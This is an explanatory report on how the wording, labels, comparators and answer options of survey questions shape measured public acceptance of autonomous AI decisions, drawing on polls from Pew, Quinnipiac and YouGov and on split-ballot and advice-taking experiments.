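# How question framing shapes measured public acceptance of autonomous AI decisions

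## What a survey question about AI decisions measures

Surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) often ask people whether they accept autonomous decisions, meaning decisions that an AI system makes and carries out without a human deciding the individual case. Such decisions can include refusing a loan, turning down a job applicant or selecting a military target. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that US government strategy documents on AI frequently cite survey results, and that surveys also influence British AI policy and the products of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

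Measured acceptance in these surveys is the share of respondents who approve, or their average approval score, on a particular question. It may differ from what people would accept in practice, and it changes with the wording. When the way a question or an option is presented changes the answers, researchers call this a framing effect.

### The parts of a question

A bank might use software to approve or refuse small loans without a loan officer reading the individual file. One pollster could ask, "Do you support banks using an AI tool that is 95% accurate to give customers faster loan decisions?" Another could ask, "Would you be willing to have a computer algorithm refuse your loan application without any bank employee having read it?" Both questions describe the bank's system accurately, but they would almost certainly get different shares of yes answers.

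Survey questions about the same task, deciding on loans, can use different labels ("AI tool", "computer algorithm"). Acceptance depends a good deal on the task. In March 2026, the broadcaster CBS News and the polling firm YouGov asked 2,500 US adults about a list of tasks. According to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), people were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, and less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes or driving their taxis.

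Acceptance also depends on how much autonomy the AI has. In a July 2026 Rutgers survey, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 34% of US adults would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call. Fewer than one in ten would let it make that call without human supervision. The question about faster loans doesn't specify the degree of autonomy, so a respondent who pictures a loan officer checking the software's work is answering a question about assistance.

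A comparator is the alternative to the AI that a question names or implies. Gallup (2026) asked Americans whether AI does various tasks better or worse than "people", and 29% thought it better at helping students with homework. Respondents could take "people" to mean a trained tutor or a tired parent. The loan questions don't name a comparator, leaving respondents to imagine a slower bank in one case and an attentive employee in the other.

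The remaining parts of the question are the performance figure, or stated accuracy, and the answer options. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from March, includes both. It asked what people would rely on if it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone and 14% the human alone, while 81% chose a combination. This doesn't show how the 81% would have split if Quinnipiac had offered only the AI and the human. People also choose middle options on vaguer questions. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 37% of US adults were "equally concerned and excited" about AI in daily life.

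### What "acceptance" can mean

A headline about public acceptance may be based on a question about whether people approve of a use, would choose AI over a human, are willing to live under the decision, or support a law. Quinnipiac asked the same 1,397 adults a version of each question in one week of March 2026.

| What people were judging | The question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A use of AI | Should the military use AI to select targets? | 36% support, 51% oppose |
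| AI instead of a human | Rely on AI alone for scans, if proven more accurate? | 3% |
| Being subject to AI | Take a job with an AI program as direct supervisor? | 15% willing, 80% unwilling |
| Rules for AI | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | 74% no |

Someone could cite 36%, 15% or 3% as the share of Americans who accept AI decisions, and each figure would be a real survey result. The tasks differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of changing what the question means. But the questions would measure different things even if the task were the same. Approving a use is often a judgment about what happens to strangers, whereas willingness puts the respondent's own job or loan at stake, and a choice between AI and a human depends on how good the human is. Support for regulation is also not the opposite of acceptance, since a person can welcome AI-read scans and want a regulator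 to license them.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, describes a 2024 study that holds the application more nearly constant. Horowitz and colleagues asked about a range of autonomous applications and found that people's willingness to use them was consistently lower than their support for policies allowing them. For example, if 50% of a city's residents support allowing driverless taxis, the share willing to ride in one is probably smaller.

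Researchers also use "acceptance" in other senses. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), participants judged whether a given system should be developed at all, then described what would change their answer. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes survey questions, which capture a population's attitudes, from experiments on how design features such as explanations affect users' acceptance.

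Results vary even among questions that all measure support for rules on AI. A second Quinnipiac University poll titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, found that 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the US government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In the Rutgers survey that summer, 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. All three surveys found majorities for some form of rules, but "strictly" is a stronger word than "standards", and the surveys reached people in different ways.

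### Two kinds of framing

Druckman (2001), in *Implications of Framing Effects*, observed that scholars in many fields use the word "frame" without a consistent definition. The most useful distinction is between equivalence frames and emphasis frames, which Brugman (2025) sets out in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*.

Equivalence framing describes the same fact in two logically equivalent ways. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, cites an experiment on job previews, which show candidates what a job is like. Candidates who learned that 85% of employees were satisfied with the job expected more of it and were readier to accept an offer than those who learned that 15% were dissatisfied. A change of scale can also frame the same fact differently, as when a journalist reports cases per 10,000 people instead of per 100.

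Emphasis framing stresses one consideration over another. In Brugman's example, a politician can present homelessness as a violation of children's right to a safe home or as a cost to the emergency services. The contrast between "faster" and "without any bank employee having read it" in the loan questions is also emphasis framing. Contrasting "95% accurate" with "wrong in 5% of cases" would be equivalence framing.

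Only equivalence framing, which describes the same fact in different ways, reveals a clear inconsistency. People are inconsistent if they accept a system described as right 95% of the time but reject it when it is described as wrong 5% of the time. If they become more favorable when a question mentions the system's speed and less favorable when it mentions the absence of a human reader, they are responding to two different relevant facts and may be weighing them sensibly.

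Drawing on Sher and McKenzie's 2006 work, Brugman notes that logically equivalent statements can still carry different information, because listeners learn something from the speaker's choice between them. A bank that volunteers its error rate, for example, may be worried about it. Respondents who give inconsistent answers to equivalent questions are therefore not necessarily careless. This matters less than it might, because most framing research doesn't compare equivalent statements. In a 2018 review of experiments on political communication, Brugman and a colleague found that about nine in ten of the frames tested were emphasis frames, which highlight different considerations. Most of this research shows that people respond to those considerations, which is little reason to criticize their judgment.

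### Isolating the effect of wording

Comparing published polls is a poor way to find out how much wording matters. In April 2025, 59% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2025) that AI would do more good than harm for "medical advances". In March 2026, 43% said the same for "health care". Opinion may have become less favorable, or people may have thought of new drugs when they heard the first phrase and of hospitals and insurers when they heard the second. On two subjects that both polls covered, the share expecting more good than harm fell by less, five points for education and four for daily life. The change of phrase therefore probably accounts for a good part of the sixteen-point drop, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from changes in opinion over the year.

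A split-ballot experiment removes that doubt. The pollster randomly assigns people in one survey to different versions of a question and compares their answers. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, knowledge of AI and anything else that might affect the answer, including things no one measured. A difference larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the wording. If the versions differ in a single word, that word is responsible, but if they differ in as many places as the two loan questions do, the experiment shows that wording matters without showing which part of it.

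The method also measures only the net shift, because no respondent sees both versions. If a phrase wins over ten people in a hundred and repels another ten, the totals stay the same.

Sánchez Olszewski applied the same logic to behaviour in a study where 750 participants played recruiters and an AI tool advised them on whom to interview. Each participant saw recommendations with either a positive, negative or neutral framing. For example, the same odds can be described as a 90% chance of hiring someone worse than this candidate or a 10% chance of hiring someone as good or better. Framing did not significantly affect participants' decisions, although they agreed less often with an AI that had a human-like identity. The study measured agreement with advice, which differs from approval of a machine that decides alone.

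A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Respondents choose between two profiles, such as two loan systems whose accuracy, speed, human review and right of appeal all vary at random. Over thousands of choices, differences in the other features average out, so researchers can estimate the effect of each one. If systems with a right of appeal are chosen in 60% of their pairings and systems without one in 40%, the right of appeal raises the chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points. The method suits questions about AI decisions, which have many details that can vary. However, the results are relative, so a system can be chosen in most of its pairings even if few people would approve of it on its own.

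### Samples and their limits

A sample's result will differ somewhat from the true population figure by chance, which is called sampling error. For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. With p at one half and 1,000 respondents, the margin is about 3 points either way. If the survey were repeated many times, a range of that width around each result would contain the true figure about 95% of the time.

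Real polls have somewhat larger margins of error than the formula gives, because weighting and sample design usually reduce precision. Quinnipiac reports a margin of 3.3 points for its 1,397 adults, where the formula gives 2.6. The margin is much larger for small groups. In a March 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, it was 4.0 points for all 1,150 adults and 8.8 for the 239 who identified with neither main party. In a split ballot with 500 people per version, the margin on the difference between the groups is about 6 points, so a real wording effect of 3 points will usually go undetected. A finding of "no effect" may therefore mean only that the sample was too small to detect one.

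The formula also requires a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Quinnipiac's interviewers try to achieve this by calling randomly generated telephone numbers. An opt-in panel draws on people who volunteered to take surveys. Rutgers recruited its 5,154 respondents through an online research company without probability sampling, set quotas for traits such as age and race, and reweighted the answers to match the population. Such adjustments can make a sample match the population on the traits they cover, but they don't guarantee that people who answer online surveys feel the same way about technology as people who don't.

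Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of 112 AI surveys used probability samples, while 43% recruited online with no quotas or adjustments. They also cite a Pew finding that 4–7% of respondents from opt-in sources give bogus answers with a positive slant. Such answers would be a minor problem for a result of 59%, but they could make up a large part of a result of "fewer than one in ten" if Rutgers' sample contained a similar share.

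Even a large random sample does not correct for a slanted question. Quadrupling the number of respondents halves the sampling error but does not reduce the bias from the wording. If a pollster asked a random 100,000 people the "faster loan decisions" question, the margin of error would fall to about 0.3 percentage points, but the pollster would know no more than before about how people would answer the other question. Testing a draft on respondents would help more, yet in Tahaei and colleagues' review of 44 papers with public surveys on AI, 38 lacked participant feedback at the design stage.

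### Why AI is hard to poll on

Attitudes are hard to measure partly because they include what people believe about a thing, how they feel about it and what they do. These parts can diverge sharply. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 51% of adults had used AI to research topics, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. In the GovAI review's database of AI surveys from 2014 to 2023, 88% of questions concerned beliefs and evaluations, 4% feelings and 7% behaviour.

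Dreksler and colleagues add that many surveys assume respondents are familiar with AI instead of measuring whether they are. Familiarity has since grown. Rutgers found that 72% of US adults had used a major AI tool by summer 2026, up from 50% in November 2024. But few respondents can have experienced an automated parole decision, and using a chatbot is not a substitute for that experience. Using AI also does not seem to bring much knowledge of it. When asked whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, daily users answered 49% correctly on average, compared with 48% for all respondents, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics.

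Under these conditions, some answers will be non-attitudes, which are answers that people with no prior opinion on the matter make up on the spot. Readers cannot tell these answers from convictions in a table of results.

The polling firm Ipsos regularly adds an invented politician to its surveys. Dreksler and colleagues report that in 2022, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about this candidate. A "don't know" option lets people avoid making up an answer, but only 11% of the questions in the GovAI review's database had one. Including one can make a large difference. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading AI development represent respondents' interests, and 46% chose the option "don't know enough about it to say". Quinnipiac didn't offer that option when it asked whether the government regulates AI enough, and 13% gave no answer. The difference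 in subject may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Unstable answers can still reflect what people care about, though. The review attributes to the political scientist John Zaller the view that people answer by averaging whatever considerations are on their minds at that moment. On this view, a wording that brings the missing loan officer to mind will change the answer of someone who cares about loan officers. It is harder to say how much democratic authority such an answer carries.

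The meaning of "AI" also keeps changing. The term covers driverless cars, chatbots and facial recognition, and experts disagree about its limits. Dreksler and colleagues note that some people associate AI with robots, and the researchers expect tools like ChatGPT to weaken that association. Respondents may therefore picture quite different technologies in 2018 and 2026, even if the question's wording stays the same.

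## Names, definitions and answer options

People picture different technologies when they hear "AI", so a pollster might get different answers by calling the same system something else. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested this in two online experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic, reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* Most participants lived in the United Kingdom.

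### What to call the system

In one experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", and rated the thing it named. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed and 36% in how tangible it seemed, but only 11% in how complex it seemed. People thought "artificial intelligence" was more capable than an "algorithm" or an "automated system", and more humanlike than most of the other things named.

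The same people then judged whether the system would do 13 tasks better or worse than a human, including reading X-rays and predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The term used for the system made no detectable difference to these judgments. On a five-point scale, ratings for every term were within about 0.14 points of those for "artificial intelligence", while ratings for the best and worst tasks (predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness) were 1.8 points apart. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison was responsible, because people who have to compare a system with a human may treat every term as meaning "not a human". They did not test this by running a version without the comparison.

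In their other experiment, the researchers told 622 people that a system "makes a decision autonomously without human intervention" about a worker called Chris. In one story the system assigns Chris to check a machine part, and in the other it evaluates his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The researchers used six names for the system, and a comparison group read about a human manager instead. The table gives the average ratings of fairness and trust, from 1 (very unfair, or no trust) to 7 (very fair, or extreme trust).

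| Who or what decides | Fairness, evaluating work | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, evaluating work | Trust, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 5.96 | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 5.56 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 5.73 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 5.89 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 5.67 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 5.91 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
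| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 5.62 | 2.48 | 4.94 |

When the system evaluated Chris's work, calling the system a "sophisticated statistical model" instead of "artificial intelligence" raised its fairness rating by about one point, more than a third of the gap between the AI and the human manager. Each group had only 40 to 48 people, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 points. "Sophisticated" is also a compliment, and the other labels don't contain one.

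When the system assigned work, the label hardly affected perceived fairness, and the "sophisticated statistical model" ranked last. So there is no fixed ranking of terms from most to least acceptable. Langer and colleagues mention two earlier studies that also support this. In one, people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for hiring, and in the other, people preferred an "AI technology" to a human for university admissions.

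The label also had no detectable effect on a seven-question measure of procedural justice, which included whether the process was consistent and whether Chris could appeal. It did affect fairness and trust, each measured with a single question. Averaging several questions may cancel out some of a label's influence, and headline poll figures usually come from single questions.

The choice of noun could have decided whether the experiment confirmed earlier research. A 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, whose stories Langer and colleagues reused, had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an algorithm that assigned work. The new experiment also found no significant difference when the system was called a "computer program" or a "robot". With the other four labels, including Lee's own word "algorithm", people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. The six trust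 ratings all lay between 4.60 and 5.28, so small differences determined which labels produced a significant result, but a researcher who had used only one label would not have known this.

Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that labels matter most where people are already uneasy about a machine deciding, because uneasy people look harder for clues about it. Two tasks are too few to establish this. All six names are also fairly ordinary. Researchers have tested a more loaded nickname, "killer robots", in surveys on autonomous weapons, and it expresses disapproval as well as naming the technology.

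Critics of AI coverage often worry about a subtler kind of naming, in which writers describe software as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems. Where one version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", the other mentioned "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, such as who is responsible for its harms and whether humans could lose control of it.

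The humanlike language made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Bayes factors can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent or tiny, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

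Another 97 people in the experiment read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their view of AI's impact on society became clearly more negative, so a text can change opinions in one sitting. But their views on whether users or developers are responsible for harms, and on AI replacing workers, did not noticeably change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about losing control of AI changed. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

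### Definitions and surrounding stories

Many polls begin with a sentence on what AI is. *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, published in May 2026 by the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies public communication, describes a pilot test of five such definitions on 250 people. All five presented AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. One added that AI lacks awareness, and another that it lacks the ability to make meaning and predictions as humans do. Participants rated nine statements, including "AI can think and reason just like humans can", before and after reading one of the definitions.

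People understood AI better after reading a definition, and 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions were a plain one, which called AI a computer process for identifying patterns, and the one that said AI has no awareness. However, everyone read a definition, so part of the improvement may have come from answering the same nine questions twice. The pilot also measured only what people thought AI was, not whether they supported it.

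In surveys that the FrameWorks Institute ran between July 2022 and March 2023, some people read a message about the humans who design AI, monitor it and interpret its results. Compared with people who read no message, they agreed about 4% to 6% less with the idea that AI doesn't need humans. If a poll on autonomous decisions opens with a definition that mentions these humans, some respondents will probably assume that a person checks each decision, and will approve of supervised decisions rather than autonomous ones.

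A survey can also include a story about where AI is heading. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested such stories on 1,936 US adults from a probability-based panel in March 2020. Some read a "social progress" text, which said that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Others read a "Pandora's box" text, which said that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The rest read both texts or neither. Everyone then gave their views on developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined these answers into a support score from 0 to 4.

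Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful text and 2.41 after the frightening one, which mentioned the end of humanity. Neither differed significantly from the 2.50 average among people who had read no story. People who had read both texts averaged 2.55. The gap between the two texts was small (d = 0.17), about a sixth of the typical spread in people's answers. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful text would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

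Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures, which had no overall effect, but their effect depended on the accompanying text. Across the 16 combinations, support ranged from 2.70 for the hopeful text with the voice assistants Alexa and Siri to 2.22 for the frightening text with film villains such as the Terminator. Comparing only the highest and lowest results tends to exaggerate a difference.

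A more recent experiment with short news articles found an effect of almost the same size. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave 1,151 people in Germany a positive or a negative article about robots that work alongside factory staff. Readers found the negative articles far more frightening. But they rated the overall value of such robots at 56.8 out of 100, compared with 60.0 among readers of the positive articles, a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations. Perceived safety moved somewhat more, from 61.4 to 55.8. (The paper labels this scale "perceived risks", but the numbers only fit its conclusion if a higher score means safer.)

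The small effect is more surprising because some of these articles went beyond framing. One pair contained contradictory predictions, a 30% fall in serious injuries and a 30% rise, rather than two descriptions of the same prediction. People seem, reasonably, to have treated a single article as weak evidence about robots in general.

Adding background to a question may also have little effect on answers about policy. In April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems, YouGov randomly gave 1,000 US citizens one of three questions about it. When the question asked only about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 57% were in favour. Support was 61% when the question cited the leaders' letter and its fears of "profound risks", and 60% when it also gave the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording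 had little effect, at least for the versions it tested.

That is fair, but the test was imprecise. With about 330 people per version, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is around 7 points. All the respondents had also just answered questions about whether AI might end the human race, which may have affected their answers more than anything in the pause question did. And when YouGov had asked the version with the letter in a much larger poll earlier that month, 69% had supported a pause. The two results for that version were eight points apart, twice the largest gap between the three versions. The letter was more recent news at the time of the earlier poll, and the preceding questions were different.

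### Middle answers and what they hide

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults a similar question later in April 2023 and estimated support for a pause at 51%. It thought its more neutral text might explain the lower figure. The survey also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, but this probably wasn't the main reason for the difference, since about as many people (21%) had taken no side on YouGov's simplest version.

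Middle answers attract more people when the question is about AI as a whole. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026, Our World in Data) compares five US surveys from that year, all with probability samples. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer, that they felt both equally. A May survey by Gallup and Bentley University also offered a middle answer and found 9% positive. In Quinnipiac's March poll, where people chose between more good and more harm, 34% expected more good and 55% more harm.

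All five surveys found more negative than positive views despite asking quite different questions, but the size of the lead varied. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey but by only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Pew's middle group may be full of mild optimists who would say "more good" if they had to choose. But Pew also asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about consequences, and someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still be nervous about it. Only a split-ballot experiment could isolate the effect of the middle answer.

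Two polls from 2023 show how hard it is to separate these influences. In January, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can "think for themselves". In that poll, 9% of respondents expected more good than harm, 41% expected more harm, and 46% chose equal amounts. In April, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and estimated that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm, with 19% in the middle. Among people who took a side, most expected more harm in the Monmouth poll and more good in the Rethink Priorities poll.

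Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description may have led people to imagine hostile machines. But Rethink Priorities also used a different sample and offered more gradations of good and harm, which may have drawn people away from the middle answer. The samples, or the three months between the polls, seem to have mattered a great deal, because the two organisations got 55% and 70% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI when they asked about it in very similar wording. That 15-point gap makes it risky to attribute the reversal to the definition.

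Changes in wording can also cast doubt on a trend. Roser notes that Pew Research Center worded its question differently when it first asked it in 2021. That version first defined "artificial intelligence computer programs" as learning tasks that humans typically do, then asked about those programs. Later versions drop the definition and ask about "artificial intelligence (AI)", with the same answer options. Pew's full results show how much the rewording matters.

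| Survey | Question | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Old wording | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | New wording | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | New wording | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | New wording | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | New wording | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | New wording | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Concern rose by one point when the wording changed, then by 14 points over the following months, while the wording stayed the same. The new wording could in principle have hidden a shift in opinion during 2022, but it can't explain the jump in 2023. A stricter comparison that starts in December 2022 still shows the trend, with the ratio of concern to excitement rising from about 2.5:1 to nearly 6:1 by June 2026.

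The jump also came largely from the middle group, which shrank by ten points, while excitement fell by five. A large middle group can therefore be a sign that opinion is about to shift.

### Whose life the question brings to mind

People may also give different answers depending on whether they think about their own lives or society. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults about both in February 2026. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one. For their own lives, the figures were 31% and 23%, a gap of 8 points rather than 24.

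This may help to explain a poll that doesn't fit Roser's pattern. In 2025, Ipsos found that 42% of Americans agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% disagreed. The newsletter Second Raven tried to explain this split in its article *What Do People Really Think About AI?* In October 2025, its researchers put the same statement to 500 US adults, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what people had been thinking of.

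Most respondents had thought only about effects on individuals, such as help with finding information or saving time. In this group, 62% said that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven writes that what people were thinking about "entirely" determined their answers. This goes too far, because nobody assigned respondents to think about society, and people who already dislike AI may be more inclined to mention job losses. Some may also have worked out their reasons after answering. But the phrase "products and services" invites people to think as customers, and that probably affected their answers.

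### From AI in general to autonomous decisions

None of the randomised experiments reversed the majority view. The performance review in Langer and colleagues' study came closest. There, a more favourable name for the system raised its average fairness rating from unfair to the middle of the scale. The apparent reversals all come from comparing surveys that also differed in their samples, their answer options or what they asked people to judge.

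A four-point shift barely matters when supporters lead opponents by 57% to 22%, as on YouGov's simplest question, but it could easily reverse the 42% to 41% split that Ipsos found. Small wording effects therefore matter most when opinion is nearly even, but most of the experiments tested questions on which one side had a clear lead.

The bigger limitation is that nearly all of these questions are about AI in general or a policy such as a pause. Langer and colleagues' second experiment was the only one in which participants were told that no human would intervene in a particular decision. They rated the fairness of an "artificial intelligence" at 5.62 out of 7 when it assigned maintenance work, almost as high as they rated a manager, but at 3.00 when it judged a worker's performance. That gap is about two and a half times the biggest effect of the label. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*,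 a 2025 review of research on public attitudes, also stresses that acceptance of automated decisions depends on the kind of decision. Pew's finding that 52% are more concerned than excited is therefore weak evidence of whether people would accept an AI that draws up their shifts or one that turns down their loan.

It is less clear whether wording would matter more or less for autonomous decisions than for AI in general. A detailed question gives people information besides the name, and Langer and colleagues expect that facts such as a system's tested accuracy would weaken the label's influence. But many polls ask in a single line whether "AI" should decide who gets a job or parole, which gives respondents little information beyond the word itself. A different word could well shift those answers by more than the few points in YouGov's test.

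## What the AI is compared with

To judge whether it is acceptable for an AI system to decide who gets parole, respondents have to compare it with whoever would decide instead. If the question doesn't say who that is, they have to imagine it, however vaguely. Someone who pictures a careful parole board will expect more of the AI than someone who pictures an overworked official with ten minutes for each file.

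Pollsters can name the alternative to the AI. A question about medical scans could name a specialist, an average doctor or a three-month wait, and a question about weapons could name a rival country's weapons. All of these would be fair questions, but they set different standards for the AI.

Psychologists have mostly studied comparisons between humans and algorithms by giving people advice and measuring whose they follow. Some experiments have found algorithm aversion, a preference for a human's judgment over an algorithm's even when the human performs no better. Others have found the reverse, algorithm appreciation.

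### An expert or a stranger

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, got both results from almost the same experiment by changing how they described the advisers. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants answered questions with a number from 0 to 100, such as how many people in a hundred would find one of two paintings more creative. Then they saw an adviser's suggestion and could change their answer. Moving from 50 to 54 after a suggestion of 58, half of the way, counted as an influence of 50%. Whoever the adviser was said to be, the software generated the suggestion by moving the participant's own answer up or down by between 6 and 9.

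In the first experiment, the human adviser was another Mechanical Turk worker, and the machine was an AI with a name like "Galaxy II Artificial Intelligence System". Both had supposedly outscored most participants in an earlier study. The AI had an average influence of 57% and the worker 45%. In the second experiment, a group of experienced experts replaced the worker, and an algorithm that combined several workers' answers replaced the AI. The experts had an influence of 58% and the algorithm 45%, so appreciation of the machine had turned into aversion of about the same size.

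Both descriptions had changed, so either change could have caused the reversal. A third experiment separated the two effects by giving each of 129 people advice from one of three humans and one of three machines.

| Adviser | Description | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | A group with years of experience | 69% |
| AI | Outscored most people in an earlier experiment | 61% |
| Computer | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 56% |
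| Algorithm | Combined several workers' answers | 51% |
| Person | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 44% |
| Another worker | Outscored most people in an earlier experiment | 41% |

The three machines' influence scores are within 10 points of each other, while the humans' scores are spread over 28 points. A researcher who tested only the experts and the algorithm would have reported aversion, and one who tested only the AI and the other worker would have reported appreciation. Averaged over all the descriptions, machines had an influence of 56% and humans 52%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After Hou and Jung corrected for multiple comparisons, the only significant differences were between the experts and the other two humans.

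Describing both sides in the same words doesn't make the comparison neutral. People already have ideas about what an "AI" or a "worker" can do, and the description adds to those ideas without replacing them. People followed the AI more than the other worker, even though both had the same record. The computer and the person also shared a description, but the difference in that comparison was too small to be conclusive.

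The samples were small because the researchers dropped about two-thirds of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks or moving the answer slider erratically. This left 47 and 36 people in the first two experiments. Taking advice about paintings is also very different from accepting an autonomous decision. But the pattern matches the earlier research that Hou and Jung reviewed. Studies that found aversion tended to compare the algorithm with a physician, an expert or "a very well qualified person", while those that found appreciation tended to compare it with other participants. A poll question comparing AI with "a doctor" will therefore probably make AI look less welcome than one comparing it with "people", even if respondents think the same of the AI in both cases.

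### Side by side, or against oneself

A pollster can show people the AI and the human side by side (joint evaluation) or ask separate groups about each one (separate evaluation). People can notice differences in a direct comparison that they overlook when they see only one option, so a preference for the AI found in separate evaluation might disappear in joint evaluation.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested this on 154 people from a university's pool of volunteers. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound too low. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 50% of the way towards it on average, and people who thought it came from another participant moved 35%. A third group could choose their adviser, and 75% chose the algorithm, so participants favoured the algorithm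 both when they were given one adviser and when they chose between the two.

People also gave more weight to algorithmic advice in tasks that seem much less suited to a machine. When they predicted how attractive someone would find a potential date, they gave advice a weight of 38% if it supposedly came from an algorithm and 26% if it supposedly came from other people. The team described this experiment to 119 academic researchers, who expected human advice to get 14 points more weight than algorithmic advice.

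The result changed more when respondents compared the AI with themselves. In another experiment, 403 people estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before seeing the data, they chose whose estimate would determine the bonus. Among those choosing between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model, but people trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger.

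Both percentages are probably too favorable to the model, since the instructions described it as a "sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts" and didn't praise the other participant. The 22-point gap between them is more informative because the model was described the same way each time. This gap may help explain why people are more willing to allow driverless taxis than to ride in one. When asked about allowing them, people think of how others drive, but when asked about riding in one, they may think of their own driving, which most drivers probably rate highly.

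Professionals may be harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals, who paid little attention to advice from any source. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had received the algorithm's advice.

None of these experiments says what the adviser would do with a decision. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, put that into the comparison. In three experiments, participants saw an algorithm and a human expert side by side and marked their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Each option came with a stated benefit. Each also either left the final say to the participant or made the decision automatically. (The samples described add up to 631 people, although the abstract gives 841.)

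In the first experiment, people imagined investing a tenth of their income. Their average preference was 3.75, not significantly different from the neutral 4, with higher scores favouring the algorithm over the human. The expected return mattered far more than who made the decision. The average was 6.20 when the expected return was 21% with the algorithm and 3% with the human, and 1.78 when the returns were swapped. Having the final say had a small effect. It had no detectable effect in the second experiment, where participants invested a real £1, but few people would worry much about losing control of such a small amount.

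In dating, by contrast, the final say mattered more than accuracy. The options were a human or an algorithmic matchmaker whose matches were either 75% or 95% accurate, and the average score of 3.5 showed a slight but significant preference for the human. An algorithm that decided automatically scored 2.22 against a human who left the choice to the client. When the human also decided automatically, the algorithm scored 3.11, and the preference for the human was half as strong.

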